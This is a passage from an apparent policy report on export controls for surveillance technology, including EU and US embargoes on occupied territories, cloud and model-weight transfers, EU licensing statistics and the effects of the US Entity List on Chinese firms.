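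The 2019 listings do not depend on the affiliates rule, but as of early December 2026 a subsidiary of a listed surveillance company usually falls outside the Entity List unless the United States has listed it by name. The difficulty of writing an ownership test does not explain the delay. Ten days after extending the suspension, the bureau put into effect a rule on advanced chips in data centres that takes account of where a customer's ultimate parent company is headquartered, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

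### One country on the licence

Listing the Xinjiang police was straightforward because China has separate police bureaus for the region. Listing works less well when one force operates on both sides of a border. The Israel Police patrol both Tel Aviv and the Old City of Jerusalem, so listing them would stop sales for use in both places.

An ordinary export licence normally names a destination country and an end user, and many forms require nothing more precise. Suppose an EU authority approves a phone-extraction tool for the Moroccan police in Rabat, and officers later take it to Laayoune in Western Sahara without selling it or giving it to anyone else. Whether they have re-exported it depends on whether the licensing government counts Western Sahara as part of Morocco. The United States has recognised Moroccan sovereignty there since December 2020, while the EU's Court of Justice treats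 the territory as separate.

Conditions on where a buyer may use the goods can deal with this, and Bromley (2015), in *End-Use Controls*, describes them as a standard tool, but they are hard to enforce. Sweden allows exports of military goods and dual-use items outside the EU only to named users, and requires its approval for any re-export. It sometimes also asked for the right to inspect equipment on site, but never did so systematically because it lacked the staff and money, and it appears to have dropped the clause.

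In November 2000 Israel assured the British government in writing that its army was not using British-supplied equipment in the occupied Palestinian territories. In 2002 Britain found that the army had built armoured personnel carriers on the chassis of old British Centurion tanks and was using them there, and the government said it could no longer rely on the assurance. Britain would have found it much harder to detect software on an army server.

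### Embargoes on Russian-held Ukraine

The EU chose a stronger method after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. *Council Regulation (EU) No 1351/2014* (2014) bans sales of a long list of goods and technology to anyone in Crimea, and to anyone else "for use in Crimea or Sevastopol". The second ban matters more for surveillance, because a ministry in Moscow could otherwise buy equipment and install it in Simferopol, Crimea's capital.

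Exporters have to judge where goods will be used from objective evidence, such as the shipment's destination, delivery postcodes and the importer's documents. Goods count as used in Crimea if the buyer uses them "continuously" there. A camera fixed to a lamp post in Simferopol would qualify, but a face scanner that Moscow police brought in for a week probably would not.

The ban on sales for use in Crimea does not apply if there are "no reasonable grounds" to think that the goods will go there. This wording was still in the version of the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) No 692/2014* (2014) in force in September 2024. The test is much more demanding than the "positive knowledge" test in the EU's catch-all control on surveillance tools. A company that sees a Simferopol postcode on a delivery schedule has reasonable grounds, even if the customer never mentions Crimea.

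Even so, the rule covers only listed products, and anything else can legally be sold for use in Crimea unless another rule prohibits it. The 2014 list uses customs categories for goods suited to transport, telecommunications, energy and mining, which are so broad that they include sewing machines and household washing machines. In February 2025 the Council of the European Union added some goods and technology that it already restricted for Russia as a whole. The restrictions were meant to refuse recognition to the annexation and put pressure on Russia, so the list was not designed around what police need to watch residents.

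A separate EU regulation covers the parts of the Donetsk, Kherson, Luhansk and Zaporizhzhia regions that Ukraine does not control. This area changes with the war. The EU's guidance for exporters, *Oblasts* (2025), notes that Ukraine held the cities of Kherson and Zaporizhzhia on 4 February 2025, so exports there were unrestricted. It refers companies to a list of occupied places that the Ukrainian authorities maintain. If it is unclear whether a destination is occupied, the exporter may have to produce a letter from the local Ukrainian administration.

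The United States treats the occupied regions as separate destinations. In a passage on licence exceptions, the Bureau of Industry and Security groups Crimea and the so-called Donetsk and Luhansk people's republics with Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria. The embargo first applied to Crimea, and the Federal Register's *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022) records its extension to the two self-declared republics.

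According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Temporarily occupied Crimea region of Ukraine and covered regions of Ukraine* (2025), exporters need a licence to send these regions anything subject to US rules, except for basic food and medicine and free software for personal communication. Even an ordinary camera or face search program needs a licence, and officials refuse applications, with limited exceptions. The rule exempts deployments by the Ukrainian government, so a Ukrainian unit could take an American radio into occupied Donetsk without a licence.

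The American embargo covers more goods than the European one but less land, because it leaves out the occupied parts of Kherson and Zaporizhzhia. It therefore doesn't cover Henichesk, in the Kherson region, where a Ukrainian military source reported face scans in shops. Britain's *Russia (Sanctions) (EU Exit) (Amendment) (No. 2) Regulations 2023* (2023) bans exports of restricted goods "to, or for use in" Crimea and the occupied parts of all four regions.

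In one example of how the different rules would apply, a firm ships street cameras to a national police headquarters in the capital, and the police plan to install them in an occupied town.

| Rule | What brings it into play | Goods covered | Effect on the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dual-use licence | The product and the destination country | Items on the control list | None, because street cameras are not listed |
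| US Entity List | The buyer's name | For the 2019 listings, everything subject to US rules | Licence needed only if that police force is listed |
| EU embargo on Crimea | The place of delivery or use | The EU's own list for Crimea | Banned if the list covers the cameras and the firm has reasonable grounds to expect their use there |
| US embargo on Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk | The occupied region as a destination | Almost everything subject to US rules | Licence needed if the firm knows where the cameras are going, and officials normally refuse |

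The place-based rules made the most difference between 2014 and 2022, when a European company could still sell many products to Russian buyers in Moscow. Since the full-scale invasion, much broader controls on Russia have stopped most of the sales that would worry a licensing officer. The Crimea embargo would become important again if governments relaxed those controls in a peace settlement but continued to reject the annexation. The Council of the European Union (2026) has renewed it until 23 June 2027.

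### The occupied Palestinian territory

No state appears to have a standing ban on exports for use in the West Bank or East Jerusalem like the EU's rule on Crimea. Governments have instead restricted exports either to Israel as a whole or for use in a particular military campaign.

Spain went furthest among the large EU states. In September 2025 its government banned exports of defence equipment and dual-use items to Israel by decree, with exceptions that the cabinet can grant in the national interest. The decree also banned imports of goods made in Israeli settlements in the occupied territory. The export ban is broader than the Crimea rule in one respect, because it covers the whole country, including an army office in Haifa. But if officials use the EU's dual-use list to decide which items the ban covers, a Spanish developer might need no permission to sell a face search system for a checkpoint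 in Hebron.

Britain and Germany came closer to a test based on place, though they designed their measures for the war in Gaza, not for cameras and databases in the West Bank. In September 2024 Britain suspended about 30 of its roughly 350 arms export licences for Israel because Israeli forces might use the items in Gaza. In August 2025 Germany stopped approving exports of military equipment that could be used there, and it lifted the restriction in November after a ceasefire. Both governments had to consider where an ally would use the equipment, so licensing officers can evidently do this without a new treaty or control list.

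The EU already has some of the tools for a broader rule. Since 2005, Israeli exporters who want lower EU tariffs have had to state the place and postcode where they produced the goods, so that customs officers can refuse the lower rate to goods from settlements. The EU could ask its exporters for similar information about deliveries. A postcode would be weaker evidence in Israel than near the Ukrainian front, because trucks drive from Tel Aviv to the settlements every day. Near the front, the EU's guidance considers diversion highly unlikely because trade across the line is practically impossible. But an authority could still refuse sales where the contract, the installation plan or the buyer's publicity pointed to a site in the West Bank.

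### Do alliances decide who faces restrictions?

A government that wanted to restrict surveillance wherever it was most intrusive would probably have written different rules. The United States has listed police bureaus in Xinjiang, but it has not listed any Israeli army or police unit over the surveillance of Palestinians. India's police in Kashmir and Morocco's in Western Sahara face no comparable restriction. On this view, the controls follow alliances, and the United States cites human rights to justify them when the target is a rival.

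Swedish arms exports provide a rare pair of similar cases. Bromley describes how anti-tank weapons sold to Venezuela in the 1980s turned up in 2009 with the Colombian guerrilla group FARC. Sweden investigated and suspended exports to Venezuela. In 2012, Swedish recoilless rifles sold to India turned up with Myanmar's army, which was under an EU arms embargo. Sweden investigated again, but there is no sign that the case affected licences for India.

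Sweden had hoped to sell India a large number of fighter aircraft, and in 2013 India signed a letter of intent for 114 Swedish-built guns. Venezuela was a much less promising customer. Bromley also gives two non-trade reasons for the difference: India cooperated more with the investigation, and its weapons had gone to another state instead of an armed group. Even with two cases this similar, the effect of politics is hard to isolate.

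It is hard to tell whether the United States lists surveillance companies because of the severity of the abuses or because of rivalry with China. Xinjiang has had the largest mass detention programme of the places researchers have documented, so the 2019 listings of Chinese companies are consistent with both motives. The United States has also acted against companies from a friendly country. In November 2021 it listed the Israeli spyware makers NSO Group and Candiru for supplying tools that foreign governments used against journalists and activists. That listing concerned the companies' foreign customers, not Israel's own conduct.

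The comparison between Crimea and East Jerusalem is more awkward for the EU, because it imposed the Crimea embargo in response to an annexation, not to surveillance. The EU refuses to recognise either Russia's annexation of Crimea or Israel's annexation of East Jerusalem, yet it bans exports of listed goods for use in Crimea but not in East Jerusalem. This is partly because EU sanctions need the agreement of every member state, so a few governments friendly to Israel can block a measure that most of the others would support.

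The usual reply is that sanctions are a tool of foreign policy and nobody should expect them to work like criminal law. The legal test for the Entity List explicitly refers to American interests. A government may reasonably press an ally in private and a rival in public, because it has different means of influencing each. Restrictions that help Uyghurs are not wrong just because none help Palestinians or Kashmiris, and a rule requiring governments to act against every offender or none would probably lead them to act against none.

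That is a good defence of a decision to impose sanctions, but a weaker one of the affiliates rule, which the United States suspended as part of a trade truce, with no suggestion that the police in Xinjiang had changed their conduct. It also fails where the law leaves a government less choice, as with the EU's duty to consider human rights in licensing and the obligations that the International Court of Justice set out in 2024. A foreign ministry can decide that sanctioning an Israeli police unit would be unwise, but it can't use the same reasoning to approve a face search system for a checkpoint in Hebron.

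## Cloud services, remote access and model weights

A delivery address is often the best clue to where a buyer will use equipment, and the EU's embargo on Crimea relies heavily on such clues. Software often has no delivery address. A police force can download it, log in to a copy on the vendor's server, or rent storage and computing power in another country. Governments disagree about which of these counts as an export.

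### An export with nothing shipped

Lawyers call the electronic export of software or technology an intangible transfer. In *The Challenge of Software and Technology Transfers to Non-Proliferation Efforts*, Bromley and Maletta (2018) classify sending a CD-ROM of controlled software abroad as an ordinary export. They count emailing controlled technical data to another country as an intangible transfer, along with travelling abroad to teach a workshop on controlled know-how.

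The EU's Dual-Use Regulation covers sending software electronically outside the EU and making it available to people there. The exporter is whoever decides to do either. Suppose a German firm puts a listed phone-extraction tool on a private web page and gives the Moroccan police the password. When an officer in Rabat downloads the tool, a copy crosses the border, and the firm needs a licence just as if it had sent them a disk.

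The German licensing authority would normally learn of the sale only if the firm applied for a licence. Customs officers have no physical goods to inspect, and investigators may need digital forensics to prove that the transfer took place. The system therefore depends on companies policing themselves. Bromley and Maletta note that compliance can mean recording every email, upload and download that contains controlled software. Dishonest exporters avoid this burden and leave little evidence.

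### Software that stays on the vendor's server

Many vendors no longer give customers a copy of their software. With software as a service, the program runs on a server, and the customer uses it over the internet without being able to download it. SIPRI compares this to web-based email. A police officer using a face search service hosted abroad would send a photograph across the border and receive a name, while the software stayed on the server.

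Whether a vendor has exported anything depends on which step the licensing authority treats as the export. According to WorldECR's *Cloud-based spyware poses export control challenge, experts warn* (2025), Germany requires a licence when a company uploads controlled software to a server outside the EU, while the Netherlands and Britain go by the location of the person using the software.

The table applies each test separately to an EU vendor that offers a listed product. In practice, an authority may combine them.

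| Server | User | If uploading abroad is the export | If access from abroad is the export |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the EU | Police in Rabat | No licence | Licence |
| In Singapore | Police in Lyon | Licence | No licence |
| In Singapore | Police in Rabat | Licence | Licence |

A test based only on uploading does not cover the sales that matter most for surveillance, in which a foreign police force uses a server in Europe. It also requires a licence for the French police to use a product from the EU single market. The user's location is a better guide to who could be harmed but is easier to disguise, since an officer can connect through a virtual private network.

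A vendor that runs its software as an online service can learn more about where it is used than one that sells it on a disk. If the contract is for use in Rabat but the logins come from Laayoune in Western Sahara, the vendor's records may show the difference. This evidence would be imperfect, because a phone's internet address can appear to be in a distant city.

The United States exempts some cloud software from its controls if end-to-end encryption prevents the cloud company and its staff from reading it. The exemption does not apply to organisations on restricted lists or to servers in embargoed countries. It makes most sense for storage, because an American firm that keeps encrypted software on a rented server in Ireland reveals nothing to the server's owner. A face search service is different because the server has to run the program and the customer abroad benefits.

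American export rules generally do not control remote access to software unless it involves exporting a controlled item, according to *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Freshfields. A foreign customer who can read controlled technical data on the server may have received an export, but one who sees only search results probably has not.

This uncertainty matters most for spyware, which is already on the control lists. France and Britain launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to limit the spread and misuse of commercial hacking tools. In *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls to Transfers*, Bromley and Brockmann (2026) still found that a lack of guidance limited what national authorities could do with export controls.

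### An army's archive in a European data centre

Microsoft stored Unit 8200's archive of Palestinian phone calls mainly in the Netherlands. The recordings entered the EU from outside, the reverse of a usual export, and the Israeli army then retrieved recordings and search results from the archive. Intercepted calls are not on the EU's control list, and export licensing offices do not license data imports.

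On an ordinary reading, nobody in this arrangement was an exporter who needed a licence. Microsoft arguably made software available to users outside the EU, but that would matter only if the software was listed or fell within the catch-all for cyber-surveillance items, and ordinary storage and transcription services meet neither condition. Engineers who help an army set up its servers may be providing technical assistance, which the EU also controls, but only when it involves listed items and serves one of a few purposes, such as weapons of mass destruction or military use in a country under an arms embargo. Israel is not under an EU arms embargo.

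Dutch licensing officials would therefore have received no application. Journalists found the archive through leaked documents and intelligence sources. A data protection regulator has stronger legal grounds to investigate, because EU privacy law covers processing by companies established in the EU even if the people recorded live elsewhere. But the regulator would first have to know that the recordings existed, and the callers probably could not have reported them.

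### Renting chips that a customer cannot buy

The United States has done more than the EU to regulate cloud services, but its concern is Chinese access to advanced AI chips. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) writes that for nearly twenty years cloud companies have understood that providing computing power is not an export. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced American chip could therefore rent time on the same chip in Malaysia.

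The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). The bill would let the Commerce Department control a foreign person's access to an item over a network from another location. Baker McKenzie notes that it covers goods, software and technology whose use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. That wording is broad enough to cover more than chips. The US government cited foreign policy when it listed the Xinjiang police, so a future administration could try to use such a law against remote face search.

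The sponsors have shown little interest in that use. Freshfields describes their aim as restricting access to AI computing, especially by Chinese companies. The department would decide which items and countries to cover. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. As of mid-November 2026, the bill had passed only the House, Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*.

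The Commerce Department issued a rule without waiting for the bill, and it took effect on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export the chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to supply a lot of computing power to certain customers. These customers are entities that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The rule does not define access as an export. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator may need a licence then.

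This indirect approach probably reflects doubts about the department's powers. The office of Senator McCormick (2025), one of the sponsors, said in December 2025 that the bureau had no authority to require a licence for remotely training AI models on American chips. Data centres that already serve these customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements open to dispute.

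The rule would do little about surveillance, partly because it applies only above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. A million two-minute calls an hour would produce about 33,000 hours of speech every hour. If one H100 could transcribe 100 hours of speech in an hour, transcribing every call would take about 330 chips, less than half the threshold.

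The other limit is the list of countries. China, Russia and Myanmar are under American arms embargoes, but Israel, India and Morocco are not. The rule is meant to stop rivals from training and running advanced AI models, and the dangers it lists include new weapons and cyber-espionage.

Tang reports that overseas data centres serving companies in countries including China and Russia must identify their end users, which is useful because it makes someone check the customer. In June 2026 two members of Congress proposed weaker oversight for cloud services generally. Their proposal, described in IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), would have cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department voluntarily, so a company that stored an army's intercepted calls would not have to report it.

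### Algorithms, training data and trained models

A supplier can also export the parts from which a customer builds its own AI system. These include algorithms, which are the general procedures by which programs learn, training data, which are the examples they learn from, and model weights, which are the learned numbers that make up the finished model. In a 2026 analysis for SIPRI, Kolja Brockmann explains when control lists cover these parts.

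Cloud services, remote access and model weights can all count as "software" or "technology". Technology means specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Software needs a licence if the control list describes it, or if its maker "specially designed or modified" it for the development, production or use of a listed item. Technology needs one only if it is "required" for a listed item to reach the performance or carry out the functions that the list controls.

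The EU's list includes communication monitoring systems, which search phone company data for police. A basic learning algorithm in such a system would normally fail the "required" test, because developers also use it for spam filters and medical scans. Suppose a contractor collects 200,000 phone records, pays analysts to label which callers belong to the same political network, and trains a model to find more such networks. If the system depends on that model for a listed function, there is a good case that the model's weights are "required".

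Data labels help the official because they record what the developer wanted the model to do. A general model has no comparable record of a single purpose. Brockmann notes that many arms producers collect and label their own data, or commission a special dataset, which helps to show that a model is specially designed. But some sensitive systems use ordinary commercial models, and he accepts that controls could not cover all of these without seriously disrupting AI development and trade.

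Large language models are harder to classify by this method because they are first trained on huge amounts of unlabelled text. Unit 8200 reportedly trained its own model partly on intercepted conversations. If a contractor had built and exported such a model, an official could infer its purpose by learning where the text came from, but not easily from the weights alone.

Developers can also adapt a general model by training a small set of extra weights, which may take up only a few hundred megabytes. A contractor could send just those weights to a customer who already had the general model. The "required" test should cover them, because it applies to the part responsible for the controlled function, but an official who checked only the general model would miss them.

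Both tests depend on a listed item, which is a serious weakness in controlling face recognition because it has no entry on the main lists. A model trained on labelled photographs of Hebron's residents has a very clear purpose, but there is usually no listed item for which it could be "required". Brockmann suggests adding face recognition to the lists, with technical parameters that would also help officials classify the data and models behind it.

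### Models that anyone can download

Export controls generally exempt software and technology in the public domain, as well as basic scientific research. Software that anyone can buy from a shop without restrictions is usually exempt too. These exemptions exist because a government cannot keep a published file from one reader while everyone else has it.

A company that publishes its model weights online is probably an exporter under the EU's definition, because it decides to make them available to people abroad. It normally needs no licence because of the exemption. Each foreign download sends a copy across a border, but authorities are unlikely to notice, and the website may record little more than an internet address. Catch-all controls are also of little help, because the publisher has no particular customer whose plans it could know.

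A monitoring tool that OpenAI reported in February 2025 included a reference to Meta's Llama, a family of American models with downloadable weights. Chinese police teams that experimented with the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen needed no foreign supplier.

In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule created a control list entry for the weights of the most powerful models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, but it excluded published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the bureau removed the entry in November 2026. Speech recognition and face matching models take a tiny fraction of that computing power to train, so the entry would not have covered them.

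To control open models, a government would have to require researchers to get permission before publishing, since nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Bromley and Maletta recount the long American dispute over encryption software, in which programmers argued that export controls violated free speech and weakened computer security. The objection seems at least as strong for a speech recognition model, which a Sahrawi activist could use to subtitle a video as easily as a police force could use it to transcribe calls.

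### Should access count as an export?

Surveillance software can show a soldier at a checkpoint the same name whether it runs on a phone or in a distant data centre. If only the phone version needs an export licence, a vendor can avoid the licence by offering the software as an online service. Online services are easier to supervise after the sale, because the vendor can see which accounts are active and close them, as Microsoft did with some services used by Unit 8200.

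Businesses object that cloud companies move data and software across borders all the time. Under a strict rule, it could be an export when a provider copies a program to another continent to balance server load, or when an engineer logs in from an airport. AmCham EU, a lobby group for American companies in Europe, warns in *Enhancing clarity on export controls in cloud computing* (2025) that unclear EU rules lead to different interpretations among member states and limit access to useful services. Crowell & Moring expects the American bill to disrupt compliance systems that companies built on the old understanding.

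The licensing burden depends on what needs a licence. Suppose a vendor has 300 foreign customers with 100 users each, and every user logs in twice a day. Licensing each login would take 60,000 licences a day, which is unworkable. Licensing each customer would take only 300, and a general licence could cover most of those customers.

The EU has not settled the question. The preamble to its 2021 regulation envisaged general licences or a common interpretation for transfers to a cloud, but in 2025 AmCham EU was still asking for detailed guidance. The European Commission (2026) announced an overall evaluation of the regulation in June. *EU opens targeted consultation to evaluate Dual-Use Regulation*, from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, gave 11 September as the deadline for comments and listed unnecessary burdens on legitimate trade among the subjects. As of early December, the EU appears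 not to have adopted any rule specific to cloud services.

The strongest case is for a narrow rule that requires the same licence for letting a foreign customer use listed software as for sending them a copy. The rule would not affect ordinary email, accounting and storage services, because the lists do not cover them. It would cover spyware and interception tools that vendors run for their customers. With a common EU version, companies would no longer face conflicting upload and access tests.

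It would still not cover an army that rents ordinary storage for intercepted calls. To cover that, a government would need a control based on the customer and the intended use, like the American rule on data centres but triggered by human rights concerns and with a much lower threshold. Such a control would be harder to justify to other customers. A cloud company can check who is renting its servers, but to find out what an army keeps on them, it might have to inspect files it has promised not to read.

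## Whether export controls reduce surveillance

Even a well-drafted export control reduces surveillance only if four conditions are met. The rules must cover the product, and officials must refuse the licence. Foreign availability must be low, meaning that the buyer can't easily get an equivalent from a country that doesn't control it. The police or army must also be unable to do the same job with the equipment and staff they already have.

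### How the conditions combine

Suppose export rules cover 30% of the surveillance products that a police force orders from abroad. If officials refuse 20% of the covered orders, they block 6% of the force's foreign orders (30% × 20%). If the force then replaces 70% of the refused products from other suppliers, its supply falls by only 1.8% (the unreplaced 30% of that 6%).

| Scenario | Orders covered | Covered orders refused | Refused orders replaced | Fall in supply |
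|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 30% | 20% | 70% | 1.8% |
| Rules cover every product | 100% | 20% | 70% | 6% |
| Officials refuse every covered order | 30% | 100% | 70% | 9% |
| The force finds no substitutes | 30% | 20% | 0% | 6% |
| Officials refuse as rarely as EU governments did in 2024 | 30% | 4% | 70% | 0.4% |

Only the 4% comes from real data. Because the shares multiply, one weak stage limits what the others can achieve. Refusing every covered order helps most in this example. According to Human Rights Watch, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights has backed a similar measure, a moratorium on licences for surveillance technology until governments can restrict it to lawful uses or sell it only to countries where independent judges authorise its use.

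A fall in supply causes a smaller proportional fall in surveillance, because a police force keeps the equipment it already owns. If a year's orders would have added 10% to that equipment, losing 1.8% of them makes the force's total less than 0.2% smaller than it would have been.

The averages also hide large differences between products. A police force can buy street cameras from dozens of manufacturers, but few companies sell spyware that can take over a fully updated phone. Refusing a single spyware licence could therefore protect an activist, even if refusing many camera licences had no effect.

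### What EU governments approve

EU governments received 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). They approved 293 and refused 13, or about 4% of decisions. The other 14 were probably pending or withdrawn. In 2023, they approved 330 and refused 20, or about 6%.

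Nearly three quarters of the applications were for systems that intercept phone and data traffic. Another 46 were for software that monitors communications, and 18 were for intrusion software. The would-be buyers were in 71 countries or territories.

Officials seem to be somewhat stricter about surveillance tools than about other dual-use goods, for which they issued 18,549 individual licences and 487 refusals, a refusal rate of about 2.6%. They also have time to review surveillance applications carefully, as governments reported 415 full-time staff working on dual-use controls. That is more than one for every surveillance application, although the same staff handle all the other licences too.

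A low refusal rate could mean that officials approve sales they should stop, or that companies drop sales they expect officials to refuse. In the second case, the control prevents exports that the statistics don't count. Some companies may not apply because they don't know the rules, and SIPRI warns that this may be true of many developers of face recognition. The EU totals are not enough to tell these explanations apart, because the Commission does not publish where the refused products would have gone.

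### Requests to 27 governments

For its May 2026 report, Human Rights Watch asked all EU governments for the licensing data they had sent to the European Commission. Seven supplied it: Bulgaria, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Poland and Sweden. Authorities in Austria, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and two Belgian regions, Brussels and Flanders, replied that they had reported no exports of cyber-surveillance items in the previous five years.

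The other governments refused, except France, which did not answer. Human Rights Watch counts 12 governments in this group, but its lists leave 13 countries unaccounted for, probably because it counted the two Belgian regions separately. The group includes France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain, which are among Europe's largest exporters of surveillance tools. The seven that provided data are therefore a poor sample and can't show how often EU governments approve dangerous sales.

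The Netherlands refused to release data although its ministry had already published a version online. The Dutch and Slovenian authorities asked the Commission how to respond, then sent Human Rights Watch refusals that copied the Commission's suggestions almost word for word. The Commission also refused to release its own copy, arguing that the data were confidential, that they were part of a continuing decision-making process, and that governments had sent them through an encrypted system.

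#### Bulgaria and Azerbaijan

Bulgaria's data listed approved exports, so the researchers could tell that these sales had been licensed. In 2022 Bulgaria licensed intrusion software, interception systems or both for Azerbaijan, where researchers had already documented surveillance of journalists and civil society groups. Azerbaijan was still in conflict with Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh.

Bulgaria also approved exports to Israel and Morocco between 2020 and 2023. Both hold contested territory, but the data don't show who the buyers were or where they would use the equipment. Circles, a surveillance company affiliated with the Pegasus maker NSO Group, has a Bulgarian export licence, but Human Rights Watch found no evidence that its products went to Azerbaijan.

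Bulgaria's economy ministry said it has a policy of "zero tolerance for abuses" and does not allow exports that conflict with its human rights commitments. It declined to discuss the sales to Azerbaijan, citing commercial secrecy.

#### Poland and Rwanda

The researchers could conclude from Poland's 2023 figures that it had licensed interception systems for Rwanda, because Polish companies had applied to export only one type of surveillance tool that year and officials had refused no applications. Human Rights Watch says that the Rwandan authorities had used Pegasus against journalists and dissidents since at least 2017.

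The Polish ministry replied that several agencies had assessed whether the equipment might be used to violate human rights and found no such risk. The law covered the product, the exporter applied and officials considered human rights, but they still approved the sale. A longer control list would not have changed this decision, though a rule requiring refusal for buyers with a record of similar abuses might have.

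#### Sweden's phone-extraction tools

Citing secrecy, Sweden gave the Commission only one of the four spreadsheets the Commission requests each year. It reported no applications or approvals for cyber-surveillance items in 2023. Trade data nevertheless show that the Swedish company MSAB has exported phone-extraction tools, which can get past a phone's passcode, to India every year since 2023.

The Swedish licensing authority explained that, under the Commission's 2024 guidelines, a tool is a cyber-surveillance item only if its maker specially designed it for covert surveillance. Sweden may still license tools that don't meet this test as ordinary dual-use goods, but those sales don't appear in the surveillance figures. This interpretation may explain why, as Il Sole 24 Ore reported, EU governments recorded no applications for forensic or investigative tools in 2024.

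Human Rights Watch found no evidence that Indian authorities had used MSAB's products to suppress dissent. The trade data don't show which Indian agency bought them, so it is unknown whether any reached the police in Kashmir.

### Why products and destinations appear on separate lists

The EU's 2021 Dual-Use Regulation requires the Commission to publish the number of applications for cyber-surveillance items by product, the countries involved and the decisions. The Commission's January 2024 guidelines ask governments to list products and destinations separately, and to give approvals and refusals only as totals. If a government licensed spyware for Azerbaijan and interception equipment for Norway, it would report two products and two countries, and readers could not tell which product went to which country.

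The Commission told Human Rights Watch that few companies exported such items, so combining the lists could reveal a company's identity or violate commercial confidentiality. Human Rights Watch replied that the regulation calls for this information and that the national data it received contained no company names.

The Commission's concern has some basis. In a country with only one or two spyware exporters, readers could easily guess which company made a sale, as the mention of Circles in the Bulgarian case suggests. But members of the European Parliament who worked on the regulation said they wanted the public to know which exports governments had approved. If the Commission's concern takes priority, the public will learn least about countries where one company dominates the trade.

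The Commission also said that member states are "solely responsible for licensing decisions", according to a Human Rights Watch press release (2026). That is legally correct, but it means nobody outside the national authorities can check those decisions.

The European Commission could change the guidelines after its current evaluation of the regulation. Its *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence* ran from 23 July to 15 October 2026 and covered the catch-all control on surveillance tools. Human Rights Watch wants governments to publish the exporter, end user, value, outcome and reasons for every application. The Commission, however, may want less paperwork. MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026) reports that the Commission said changes might be needed to address new security threats while reducing administrative burdens on business. As of early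 December, the Commission appears not to have published any findings.

### What listing did to Chinese companies

American controls on the Xinjiang police and their suppliers are a better test of the later conditions, because the rules cover nearly all American products and officials refuse almost every licence. If the controls fail to reduce surveillance, the likely reasons are that substitutes are available and the police can keep using the equipment they already have.

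*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) provides the best broad evidence that being put on the Entity List hurts companies. The three economists work at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. They compared listed firms with similar unlisted ones, using accounts from 2012 to 2024. On average, listing reduced revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and total assets by 36%. It did not significantly change solvency, which suggests that most firms shrank but survived.

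These averages cover all kinds of listed firms, not only surveillance companies. The economists also couldn't see whether listed firms moved business to new companies with the same owners. If some did, those companies may have received part of the lost revenue.

A smaller company can also go on serving the police. Fortune (2019) reported that many of the companies listed in October 2019 said they had expected the decision and prepared for it. Hikvision executives told investors that month that the company was large enough to withstand the sanctions and develop its own technology in the longer term. TechCentral reported that the company still saw its home market as a rich source of revenue, even as its American business shrank. According to Hikvision's accounts, its revenue rose from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to about 92 billion in 2024. It might have grown faster without the listing,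 but the listing did not stop it from making cameras.

Researchers disagree about whether adding firms to the US Entity List slows innovation. In *Technological Decoupling?*, a 2024 World Bank paper, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues matched the list to a patent database and identified 182 Chinese firms listed by 2021. They found that listing reduced both the number and the quality of the firms' patents. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. The decline was smaller for firms that already held many patents, and Chinese firms that developed technologies used in the sanctioned fields patented slightly more.

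Albertson and colleagues cite four other recent papers that found the opposite, that listing increased firms' research spending, patenting or other measures of innovation. The results may be compatible, because a company that has lost an American supplier could file many patents on replacement parts while producing fewer important inventions. Albertson and colleagues also describe research by Crosignani and others, who found that Chinese companies replaced lost American suppliers with Chinese and other foreign ones.

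None of these studies measured surveillance itself. To estimate how export controls affected it, researchers would need to know how many cameras the Xinjiang police would have installed, or how many people they would have stopped, without the listings. The Chinese procurement records that C4ADS collected show that police there kept buying into 2025, but not how much more they might have bought otherwise.

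### Advanced chips in Xinjiang

American chips were helping Xinjiang's police analyse video before the 2019 listings. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarises a New York Times investigation by Paul Mozur and Don Clark into sales by Intel and Nvidia to Sugon, a Chinese supercomputer maker. Sugon's marketing made clear that it would use the technology for surveillance. Intel and Nvidia had presented the project as a success, but later said they hadn't known it might be used to violate Uyghurs' privacy and rights. The United States put Sugon on the Entity List in June 2019, after the company had built a computing centre in Urumqi that served the police.

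In July 2025 Bloomberg reported much larger plans. Its reporters used investment approvals, tenders and company filings to identify about three dozen data centres in Xinjiang and neighbouring Qinghai. The developers planned to install more than 115,000 advanced Nvidia chips, mostly at one site in Xinjiang, although American rules at the time barred their sale to China.

Bloomberg's reporting is good evidence that companies building data centres in Xinjiang wanted banned Nvidia chips, but it couldn't establish that they had obtained them. Former American officials estimated that there were only about 25,000 banned Nvidia chips in all of China. The reporting also didn't connect the data centres to the police. Companies build in Xinjiang partly because land and electricity are cheap, and the documents described AI computing for commercial customers.

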